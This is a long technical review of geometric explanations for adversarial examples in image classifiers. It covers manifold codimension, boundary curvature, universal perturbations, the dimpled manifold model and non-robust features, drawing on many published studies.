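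The derivation suggests two remedies. The first is to start from smaller weights. With a standard deviation of 1/(n√2) instead of 1/√n, the off-subspace gradient is at most 1/√n, and an attacker needs a perturbation about as long as the image. The second is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. It multiplies the frozen parts by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the frozen parts halve about every 14,000 steps.

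Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on three-layer networks, using random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected to 32 dimensions. With smaller initial weights, attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks both needed larger perturbations. Attacks within the subspace were about as easy as before.

Real images do not fit the assumption well. Training leaves a weight unchanged only along directions in which no training image has any component, so the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. A curved 26-dimensional manifold can span hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 5% is spread over the remaining directions. Weights along these remaining directions probably change slowly rather than not at all, much like the slow learning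 along low-variance directions in the tilting account.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, raised the further objection that the vulnerability Melamed's group found depends on large initial weights and on stopping training early. If training on a logistic loss continues for long enough, the weights grow without limit within the subspace, and their frozen parts become negligible by comparison. Training always stops at some point, so the effect can still matter, but Haldar and colleagues wanted an explanation that also holds at full convergence.

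In their model, each class consists of several k-dimensional clusters. A random vector with components in all n directions shifts each cluster to its place. The shifts are part of the training inputs, so they also enter the weights. An attacker can exploit this by adding the off-manifold parts of one class's shifts and subtracting those of the other class.

Let q be the number of clusters, c the smaller class's share of them, τ² the variance of the shift in each coordinate, and g = n − k the dimension gap. For a network trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an off-manifold perturbation that changes the label exists with

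L2 size at most of order k / (c √(q g τ²)),

L-infinity size at most of order k √(2 log 2g) / (c g τ).

If the total length of the shifts stays the same as n grows, so that τ² is proportional to 1/n, the L-infinity bound goes to zero while the L2 bound levels off. Much of this contrast arises because a vector of fixed length has smaller entries when it is spread over more coordinates.

Under this assumption, the L2 bound is proportional to √(n/(n − k)), the same factor as in Melamed's theorem. This factor is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 with k = 26, and it cannot fall below 1. Both theorems therefore predict that the L2 distance to the boundary hardly changes once nearly all directions lead off the manifold, as they already do for photographs.

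The experiments broadly agree. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST images, which raises n without changing the distances between images. The L2 perturbation needed to reduce a convolutional network's accuracy to a low level fell at first and then levelled off. The L-infinity perturbation also fell. A classifier could ignore a constant border, so the loss of robustness came from training and not from a harder task. In simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which supports Haldar and colleagues' view that frozen weights are not the main cause.

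They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed with resolution, while accuracy under an L-infinity attack fell as resolution rose. But the same L-infinity limit allows an L2 perturbation five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64, so part of the drop would occur even if the boundary stayed at the same L2 distance.

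*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) presents a more general theory. It defines the "escape energy" of a point on a data manifold as the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary by an allowed path. This definition takes the classifier as given, so the theory does not establish where training puts the boundary. Huang describes the theory's scope as structural rather than algorithmic.

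### Does the number of pixels matter by itself?

If codimension causes adversarial examples, more pixels showing the same content should make classifiers easier to fool. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier is vulnerable to perturbations of L2 size ε on the original images, every classifier is vulnerable at bε on the enlarged ones, and vice versa. The best achievable robustness therefore grows by a factor of b, as does the L2 norm of the images, so the task is no harder relative to that norm.

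Networks trained in the ordinary way did not reach that limit, and they became much easier to fool as the images grew. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool a network doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem allows. Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. The two have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136) and nearly the same codimension, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Codimension can't explain that difference, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

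Vulnerability can also grow with n for a reason unrelated to manifolds. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from Goodfellow's sum over pixels and correct it for the usual size of the weights, which is about 1/√n. The effect on the output then grows like √n rather than n. They proved this for most standard architectures at initialization and found that the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training but faded under strong regularization. A rise in vulnerability with image size is therefore weak evidence for the codimension argument. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also reports that robustness generally fell as images grew, but that very small images made networks less robust too under most of the attacks.

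The largest test so far is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank large images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, rather than enlarging small ones. They trained 192 networks on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to their generators. For each network they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, along with the L2 length it implies.

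| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels wide | Mean squared change, 400 pixels wide | L2 length, 64 pixels wide | L2 length, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel value fell by a factor of about 6 to 23, so networks were clearly easier to fool on the larger images for a given visible distortion. Because the number of dimensions rose 39-fold, the L2 distance still grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. These results lie between two predictions. If the L2 distance had stayed constant, as the theorems on off-manifold directions roughly predict, the change per pixel value would have fallen 39-fold. If the distance had grown in step with the images, as it did for the enlarged digits, the change per pixel value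 would not have fallen at all. Some unprotected networks did worse than either prediction. On the AI-generated pictures, for example, the L2 distance for an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

Shrinking an image also removes detail, so this experiment does not vary the pixel count alone. In the AI-generated pictures, for example, the faint traces that distinguish one generator from another may survive only at high resolution. A network that relies on such traces would be easy to fool regardless of the codimension.

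One of the architectures uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and first resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network's input size never changes. The change per pixel value needed to fool the unprotected version was still 6.5 to 26 times smaller for the largest pictures than for the smallest. A wider first layer with more frozen weights cannot explain this drop, so the remaining explanations are finer detail in the pictures or finer control for the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the general trend comes from high-dimensional geometry combined with the data or from the architecture of the networks.

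## The view that dimension and boundary curvature explain small perturbations

An image can lie very close to a decision boundary and still be safe from random noise, because in a high-dimensional space almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much longer random noise must be than the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary. Their theory uses only the ambient dimension n and the curvature of the boundary, and does not involve a data manifold.

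### Random noise near a flat boundary

Let d be an image's distance from the decision boundary, and let u be the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a step of length t along another unit vector v brings the image t(u·v) closer to it, so the image reaches the boundary when t = d/(u·v).

If v is random, we can rotate the axes so that u is the first axis, and u·v is then simply v's first coordinate. The squares of v's n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so each square averages 1/n. The typical size of u·v is therefore 1/√n, and the step needed is about

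t ≈ d√n.

The distance d√n is 55 times the boundary distance d for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for an ImageNet photograph. The required step length varies a lot between directions. Even if the step can go either way along v, half of all directions need more than 1.5 times d√n, while one in twenty needs only about half of d√n.

Fawzi and colleagues call this a blessing of dimensionality, because a classifier can be robust to noise even on images very close to the boundary. The effect explains the early MNIST result in which random noise caused no errors, even though smaller adversarial perturbations made the network misclassify every image. It doesn't explain why the images are so close to the boundary, because the calculation takes d as given.

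### Attacks within a random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues also studied what they call semi-random noise. Here chance picks a subspace of m dimensions, and the attacker picks the best direction inside it. That direction is the part of u that lies in the subspace. Its squared length averages m/n, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length

d√(n/m).

An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be invisible. In one demonstration, the subspace contained combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, with n/m = 228. Adding an imperceptible mixture of these words to an image changed a network's label for it to "pineapple".

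This formula can fail if the boundary is curved, because the boundary bends away from its tangent plane as the perturbation moves sideways. If the radius of curvature is R, the gap between the boundary and the plane is about t²/(2R) after a sideways step of length t. A semi-random perturbation is mostly sideways, so t is about d√(n/m) and the gap is about d²n/(2mR). The formula holds only if this gap is small compared with d.

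The theorem makes this precise. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at its most sharply curved point. They prove the √(n/m) rule, up to constant factors, when

κd ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/n).

The constant ζ is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds and much larger when m is small. With ζ = 1, the gap at this limit is a tenth of d, and for m = n/100 the radius R must be at least 500 times the boundary distance. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, because the boundaries of three classes can meet in sharp corners even when every classifier score is linear.

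They tested the rule on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they compared the shortest perturbation they could find in a random subspace with the shortest they could find anywhere. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times √(n/m) for every network and every m from n/4 down to n/100. Results varied more from image to image when the subspace was small. At m = n/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 on MNIST, where the subspace had only about eight dimensions, and at most 0.08 on ImageNet.

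This is a very good fit, but the smallest subspace contained 1% of the dimensions, so the experiment did not test fully random noise. For that case, the theorem requires a far flatter boundary. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The curves in these slices were flat enough to satisfy the condition for m around n/1,000.

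### What errors in noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse, to infer the distance to the decision boundary from errors on noisy images. Image classifiers make some of these errors, and if the boundary is flat, the error rate determines how close it is.

Suppose we add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The part of the noise that points along u is then also normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. An error occurs when this part exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

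μ = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The whole noise vector has a length of about σ√n, which does grow with the dimension. An error rate of 1% gives d = 2.33σ. On CIFAR-10 the noise is about 55σ long, so the nearest error is some 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

| Error rate in noise | Boundary distance | Noise length ÷ boundary distance, CIFAR-10 | Noise length ÷ boundary distance, ImageNet |
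|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 24 | 167 |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 15 | 104 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 7.94σ | 7 | 49 |

The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Even at σ = 0.6, which is heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 5 requires an error rate below one in 10¹⁵.

To test whether real networks follow the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results lay close to d = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with a boundary further away than the formula predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect from the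 error rates in noise, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary.

The agreement is looser for single images. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, it would be 0.246 away, but an attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could end in any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would cause 38% of the noisy copies to be classified as "indri", so either the noise often produced that label too or the boundary with "indri" is far from flat.

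The classical Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result for noisy images without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the largest distance possible, and a flat boundary attains it. The theorem doesn't cover the original image, which could be far from every error even when at least half of its noisy copies are close to one.

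The five networks Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the limit. Moving errors much further from noisy images would therefore require reducing the error rate in noise, which is difficult. A CIFAR-10 network they trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

On MNIST, robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to noise. Mądry's adversarially trained network resists small L-infinity perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly under noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this network learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which violates the assumption that the boundary is flat.

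Noise can also push an input across several class boundaries at once, so adding up the separate probabilities would count some errors more than once. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) solve this with a multivariate normal distribution that has one variable for each rival class. The correlations between the variables are the cosines of the angles between the boundaries' normals. For curved boundaries, they replace each distance with the first-order estimate |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. For a class of quadratic boundaries, they prove an upper bound on the resulting error that grows with the noise level and the curvature.

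### Universal perturbations

Boundary curvature has been used to explain universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool a network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built them in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would make it succeed, added it, and shrank the total to the allowed size if necessary.

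For each of six ImageNet networks, a single perturbation that altered pixel values by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale changed the network's predictions on 78% to 94% of new images. The perturbations also worked on other networks. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on more than half of the images.

Part of the explanation holds even if the boundaries are flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normal directions of the boundary near many images and found that most of these directions lie close to a subspace of far fewer than n dimensions. By the argument for random noise, a random vector in an m-dimensional subspace that contains all the normals needs a length of about d√m to cross the boundary, rather than d√n. They compared three kinds of perturbation on CaffeNet, another ImageNet network, all with an L2 norm of 2,000 (about 4% of the norm of an average image).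 Fully random vectors fooled the network on 10% of images, random vectors from a 100-dimensional subspace of normals on nearly 38%, and the universal perturbation on 85%.

Flat boundaries don't easily explain rates as high as 85%. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, any fixed step that moves one class towards the boundary moves the other class away from it, so it can fool the classifier on only half of the images. A boundary that bends around the images doesn't have this limitation. If the boundary is a circle of radius R and an image lies inside it, at a distance of 1 from the edge, a step at a right angle to the shortest path reaches the boundary after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is 4.4 for R = 10 and 14 for R = 100. The same step would never reach a flat boundary. A step in the opposite direction reaches the circle after the same distance.

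Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this picture into a theorem. Measure lengths in units of the boundary distance, which they take to be the same for every image. Suppose there is an m-dimensional subspace such that, for almost any image, the boundary bends towards the image with curvature at least κ along a random direction in the subspace, with probability at least 1 − β. Then some vector v of length at most

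‖v‖ ≤ (1/κ) · √(2 log(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

changes the prediction on at least a share 1 − δ − β of all images, provided the boundary keeps this curved shape out to that length. The term 1/√κ is, up to a constant factor, the sideways distance to the circle. The other term allows for the fact that v may point slightly away from the boundary for some images. It shrinks as m grows, because a random direction in a large subspace is nearly perpendicular to any given normal. For κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 34 boundary distances. It doesn't depend on n, whereas random noise on an ImageNet photograph needs about 388.

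To find such a subspace, they used 100 CIFAR-10 training images and a small network called LeNet. At the boundary point nearest to each image, they computed the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary curves, and then averaged the 100 matrices. The leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions along which the boundary bends most strongly towards the images overall. On 1,000 new images, the boundary was still positively curved on average in this subspace, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

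Random vectors from the curved subspace changed the network's prediction on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs to change it on most images. Random vectors of the same length from a subspace of normals to the boundary changed fewer predictions. The boundary was almost flat along random directions because most of its principal curvatures were close to zero. A random subspace contains very little of the few strongly curved directions, so their existence is consistent with the earlier finding that boundaries behave as if flat.

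The curved subspace also helps to explain why retraining on universal perturbations achieved little. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group retrained an ImageNet network on images altered by ten universal perturbations, but a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76% of images, down from 94%. A network that learns to resist some directions in the subspace remains vulnerable along others. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) confirms that different images largely share their curved directions. However, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the mean curvature near adversarial examples tends to be negative in ordinarily trained networks.

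Shared curvature explains well why one perturbation can fool a network on many images, but it doesn't explain the much shorter perturbations that fool it on a single image. On ImageNet, random noise needs an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network, so by the √n rule the boundary is about 50 away. The universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000, about 40 times that distance.

### Attacks in few dimensions

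In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) objected that the curvature theorem's conditions are difficult to verify in practice, because they refer to the boundary point closest to each input, which is hard to find. They also objected that the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation only inside a subspace that must already be suitably aligned with the network's gradients.

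One theory was meant to cover attacks in any subspace, because attackers who can only query a network often succeed while searching very few dimensions. An attack of this kind on ImageNet succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. The theory's conditions use the gradient at the input itself, which is easy to compute. A subspace V is "adversarially viable" with parameters α and δ if, for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, the projection of the unit-length gradient onto V has length at least α. For a random m-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space, α is about √(m/n). The leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix span a subspace with a much larger α when the gradients of different inputs are similar. If ten eigenvectors account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, then for at least 86% of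 inputs, the gradient's projection onto the subspace spanned by those eigenvectors is at least half as long as the gradient.

Suppose also that the gradient's length is at least b for all but a share γ of inputs, and that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. For perturbations of length ε ≤ αb/L, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that

share of inputs fooled ≥ P( f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ αε/2 ) − δ − γ.

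The attacker steps along the part of the gradient that lies in V. If the network were linear, this would lower the score by at least αε‖∇f(x)‖. Changes in the gradient along the step can cancel at most half of this reduction, which accounts for the factor of 2. When V is random, the result has the same √(n/m) dependence as semi-random noise, apart from that factor.

A larger L weakens the guarantee, because the proof must allow for a boundary that bends away from the input, which lengthens the attacker's path. This is consistent with the theory of universal perturbations, where curvature has the opposite effect because the boundary bends towards the input and shortens the path.

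In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share of fooled inputs was always at least as high as the theory predicts. Dohmatob and colleagues treated the gradient as constant when they calculated these predictions. The experiments therefore show that a flat approximation gave a valid lower bound for these networks, but they provide little evidence about the curvature terms.

Their paper also draws on results about untrained networks that may explain why the boundary is so close. The simplest case is a linear classifier f(x) = w·x with n random weights of variance 1/n. Its gradient w has a length of about 1. The score is a sum of n terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so the score and the distance to the boundary are both typically about ‖x‖/√n. On ImageNet, that is 0.26% of the image's length. Similar results hold for wide networks with random weights. The 0.26% figure is close to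 the 0.19% that DeepFool found for GoogLeNet, though this may be a coincidence because GoogLeNet is trained. Dohmatob and colleagues could extend their proofs only to two-class networks whose hidden weights stay close to their random starting values, and they leave fully trained networks as an open problem.

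## The dimpled manifold model and its critics

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021, revised 2022), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed that training first pulls the decision boundary towards the data manifold until the two nearly coincide, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that it passes just on the correct side of each training image. They list three testable claims: that natural images lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, that a trained network's boundary passes very close to this manifold, and that the network's gradient near an image is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

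### A sheet inside a cube

For simplicity, they consider only two classes. In a three-dimensional illustration, all natural images lie on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, so n = 3 and k = 2, with clusters of class A and class B scattered over the sheet. In the usual picture, for which they cite a 2017 lecture by Goodfellow, the boundary consists of vertical walls between the clusters, and an attacker has to move along the sheet to reach one. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary is a second sheet lying almost flat against the first. It dips slightly below the images of class A and rises slightly above those of class B, so a tiny step down or up crosses it.

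A simple formula covers both pictures. Let z be the height in the cube and let

f(x, y, z) = g(x, y) + s(z − 0.5),

where the classifier predicts A if f is positive. On the data sheet z = 0.5, so g is the score that images actually receive, and s is the rate at which the score changes with height. If s = 0, the boundary consists of vertical walls wherever g = 0. Otherwise it lies at height 0.5 − g(x, y)/s.

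If s = 20 and an image has a score of 0.8 where the score changes by 2 per unit of distance along the sheet, the boundary is 0.04 below the image, but an attacker who stays on the sheet has to move about 0.4 to reach it. The gradient is less than 6° from vertical. The boundary is close when s is large compared with the scores on the sheet, and the gradient is nearly perpendicular when s is large compared with the slopes of those scores along the sheet. The claims about the boundary and the gradient are therefore largely the same claim, that s is large.

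### Why the boundary should cling

Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of metal that training hammers into shape. Where the boundary starts well above the data sheet, images of class B are already on the correct side, so training leaves the boundary alone near them. Images of class A are on the wrong side, so training knocks the boundary down a little at each one. Where the boundary starts too low, training knocks it upwards at images of class B. After many blows, the boundary follows the data sheet closely, with a dimple at each training image.

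They also suggest why s would become large. A boundary with shallow dimples bends less between neighbouring images of opposite classes, which they argue makes the classes easier to learn.

This reason doesn't work in the flat example. Every training image has z = 0.5, so the term with s vanishes and the training loss is the same for any s. A network with a gently dimpled boundary and one with vertical walls have to learn the same g. The frozen random weights that Melamed and two colleagues later analyzed can produce a large s, but those weights are left over from initialization, not shaped by training.

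The best reply is that real data manifolds are curved. A direction that leads off a curved manifold at one point may lead along it at another, so the weights on that direction do affect the training loss. The group's tests on artificial data support this. When the manifold was flat and a flat boundary could separate the classes, the gradient stayed almost entirely within the manifold. On two curved manifolds, it was far closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. High codimension alone therefore doesn't make a boundary cling to the manifold.

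They also trained small networks on two- and three-dimensional data, where the whole decision boundary can be drawn. The inputs lay on a horizontal line halfway up a square, or on a sheet halfway up a cube. Each network had 4,000 hidden units with fixed random output weights of 1 or −1, and training lasted 200 epochs. At the training points, the gradients were almost perpendicular to the line and roughly perpendicular to the sheet. Chance doesn't explain this, because the off-manifold share of a random direction is only a half in the square and a third in the cube.

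The networks' starting weights might explain it, though. With 4,000 output weights of size 1 and PyTorch's default starting weights, the score already changes by about 15 to 18 per unit of height before training begins. The height of the line also matters. Every input has a vertical coordinate of 0.5, so training can shift the score by changing the weights on that coordinate. If the line were at height 0, only weight decay would change those weights.

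### The distance to the boundary during training

To look for clinging in a larger network, Shamir and colleagues trained one to sort CIFAR-10 images into two classes, one for the even-numbered labels and one for the odd-numbered labels. After each epoch, they attacked 100 random images until the predictions flipped, and averaged how far the images had moved. This average distance fell in the early epochs and then stayed roughly level. They interpret the fall as the clinging phase and the level period as the dimpling phase, since shallow dimples hardly change the average distance.

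However, the boundary was already close to the images at initialization, so training didn't have to move it far. The earlier estimate for random weights, ‖x‖/√n, predicts a distance of only 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, had already tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. They used DeepFool to estimate it for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The images were very close to the boundary before training, and the average distance jumped after the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later, and was still falling late in training, when accuracy barely changed. They report the same pattern for MNIST and CIFAR-10, though they left the CIFAR-10 results for a later version of the paper.

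This pattern supports part of the hammer account. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous epoch. The boundary seems to move gradually toward these images until it passes them, as it would under repeated small blows. But the jump in distance after the first epoch doesn't fit a boundary that starts far away and settles onto the data. To first order, the distance is |f|/‖∇f‖, so it rises while the scores grow faster than the gradient and falls once the gradient grows faster.

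Mickisch and colleagues reject overfitting as an explanation for the later fall, because the distance shrank while test error was still improving. They also reject a lack of capacity, because the same architectures kept the boundary further away under adversarial training. Neither set of curves shows that the boundary lies parallel to the data manifold, because both measure only the distance to the boundary, not the direction in which it lies.

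Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a dataset in which fitting wrong labels brings the decision boundary close to the data. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of 0.9 on this task. A standard network was also robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

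To fit the wrong labels, the network must bend the boundary around single images in the middle of a cluster, much like the dimples in the dimpled manifold model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, point out that standard networks become vulnerable on this dataset only with label noise or overfitting. So the boundary doesn't cling to every low-dimensional dataset, and here it moved close to the images at the end of training rather than the beginning.

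### What the model explains

If the decision boundary does hug the data manifold, several odd facts about adversarial examples make sense. Networks tell real cats from real guacamole very well, yet every picture of a cat has an image right next to it that they label as guacamole. In the model, this image lies in a region below the cats that the network labels as guacamole although it contains no natural images. Shamir's group calls such images pseudo-guacamole, and no real guacamole image is anywhere near the cat. In a talk at MIT, *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir also stressed that networks label such images with very high confidence. The steep slope of the network's score accounts for that, because a second tiny step past the boundary changes the score as much as the first. And since the boundary runs roughly parallel to the manifold, the perturbations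 needed for different images have similar lengths.

The model's explanation of why perturbations look like noise is weaker. Shamir and colleagues argue that an attacker moves perpendicular to the direction of the guacamole images, so nothing green or mushy appears. A random perpendicular vector spreads its length over all the pixels and looks like static. But this requires the perturbation to be random, and they give a different cause in an appendix to the same paper. L-infinity attacks change nearly every pixel by the same amount, which magnifies the tiny gradients in the background. L2 attacks on the same kind of network produce perturbations that follow the outline of the object.

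Adversarial training should make the dimples deeper. If the boundary is ε away from an image, a confident adversarial example is about 2ε away, and training on it with the correct label pushes the boundary down by roughly another 2ε. Suppose an image of class A and one of class B are a distance of 1 apart on the sheet. With dimples 0.05 deep, the boundary rises by 0.1 between them, an average slope of about 6°. With dimples 0.5 deep, the average slope is 45°. Shamir's group argues that a boundary with such sharp turns is harder to learn and may miss small clusters, which would explain why robust networks need more training and lose accuracy on ordinary images.

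Measurements are consistent with the model's prediction that adversarial training deepens the dimples. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the average L2 distance from MNIST images to the decision boundary nearly doubled. A steeper boundary should also turn the gradient towards the manifold, and *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that adversarial training improves this alignment. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports the converse, that aligning gradients with the main variations in the data makes networks harder to fool with gradient-based attacks. The tilting account predicts both results too, since adversarial training also penalizes weights on low-variance directions. The results are evidence that robust networks rely less on off-manifold directions, but they are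 not evidence that ordinary training produces a dimpled sheet.

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the model soon after it appeared. In a video of 27 June 2021, also titled *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, he presents an alternative that he calls the "stretchy feature model" and discusses whether the paper had debunked Goodfellow's claim. He also published replication code. He says in the video that he is "not an authority" and is only giving his opinion.

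### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

A more demanding test of the model is to explain an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and used it to alter every training image slightly, so that the network assigned the image to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, but a new network trained only on this dataset classified many unaltered test images correctly.

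In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In another, the true class determined the wrong one, so all birds might become cats and all cats deer. The second version is the stricter test. With random labels, the attack could slightly strengthen a visible trait of the assigned class, and the new network could learn from that. With a fixed rule, visible traits still match the original class, so learning from them would make the network misclassify ordinary images. The network trained under the fixed rule still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, when chance is 10%.

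Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features. A feature is any function φ of the image, normalized to mean zero and variance one. With labels y = ±1, it is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Networks use any useful feature, including faint patterns that people cannot see. An attack replaces the faint patterns of a cat with those of a deer, and a network that learns the deer patterns can use them to recognize real deer.

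Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which they say doesn't necessarily contradict the feature-based one. For the question "cat or not?", the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the birds, with heights measured from the original data sheet. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and birds up by 2ε.

| Images | First boundary | Height after the attack | Assigned label | Second boundary |
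|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −ε | −2ε | not cat | −ε |
| Birds | +ε | +2ε | cat | +ε |

If the second network's boundary also lies ε from its training images, it is in the same place as the first network's. Unaltered cat images, at height 0, are again above it, and unaltered bird images are again below it.

The explanation is weakest in the final column. A flat boundary at height 0 would already give every altered image its assigned label, so the data doesn't require dimples. The unaltered images would lie exactly on that boundary. An altered cat still looks like a cat but is labeled "not cat", so training lowers the score g of cat-like images, which puts unaltered cats on the wrong side. The explanation works only if the boundary moves closer to the altered images for some reason other than reducing the loss.

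Ilyas and colleagues considered a very similar possibility, in which a feature combines a visible, useful part with a fragile part that carries no information about ordinary images, as in g + s(z − 0.5). An attack would flip only the fragile part, so a new network trained on the attacked images would connect the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. Since their networks succeeded, they concluded that the fragile directions must carry real information.

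Geometrically, ordinary cats would have to sit very slightly higher than ordinary birds. A boundary at height 0 would then classify many of them correctly, which would explain the experiment without dimples. This height difference is like the beak in the earlier example of birds and insects, a trait that varies little but separates the classes. It means that the attack directions are not strictly off the manifold, if the manifold includes every variation found in natural images.

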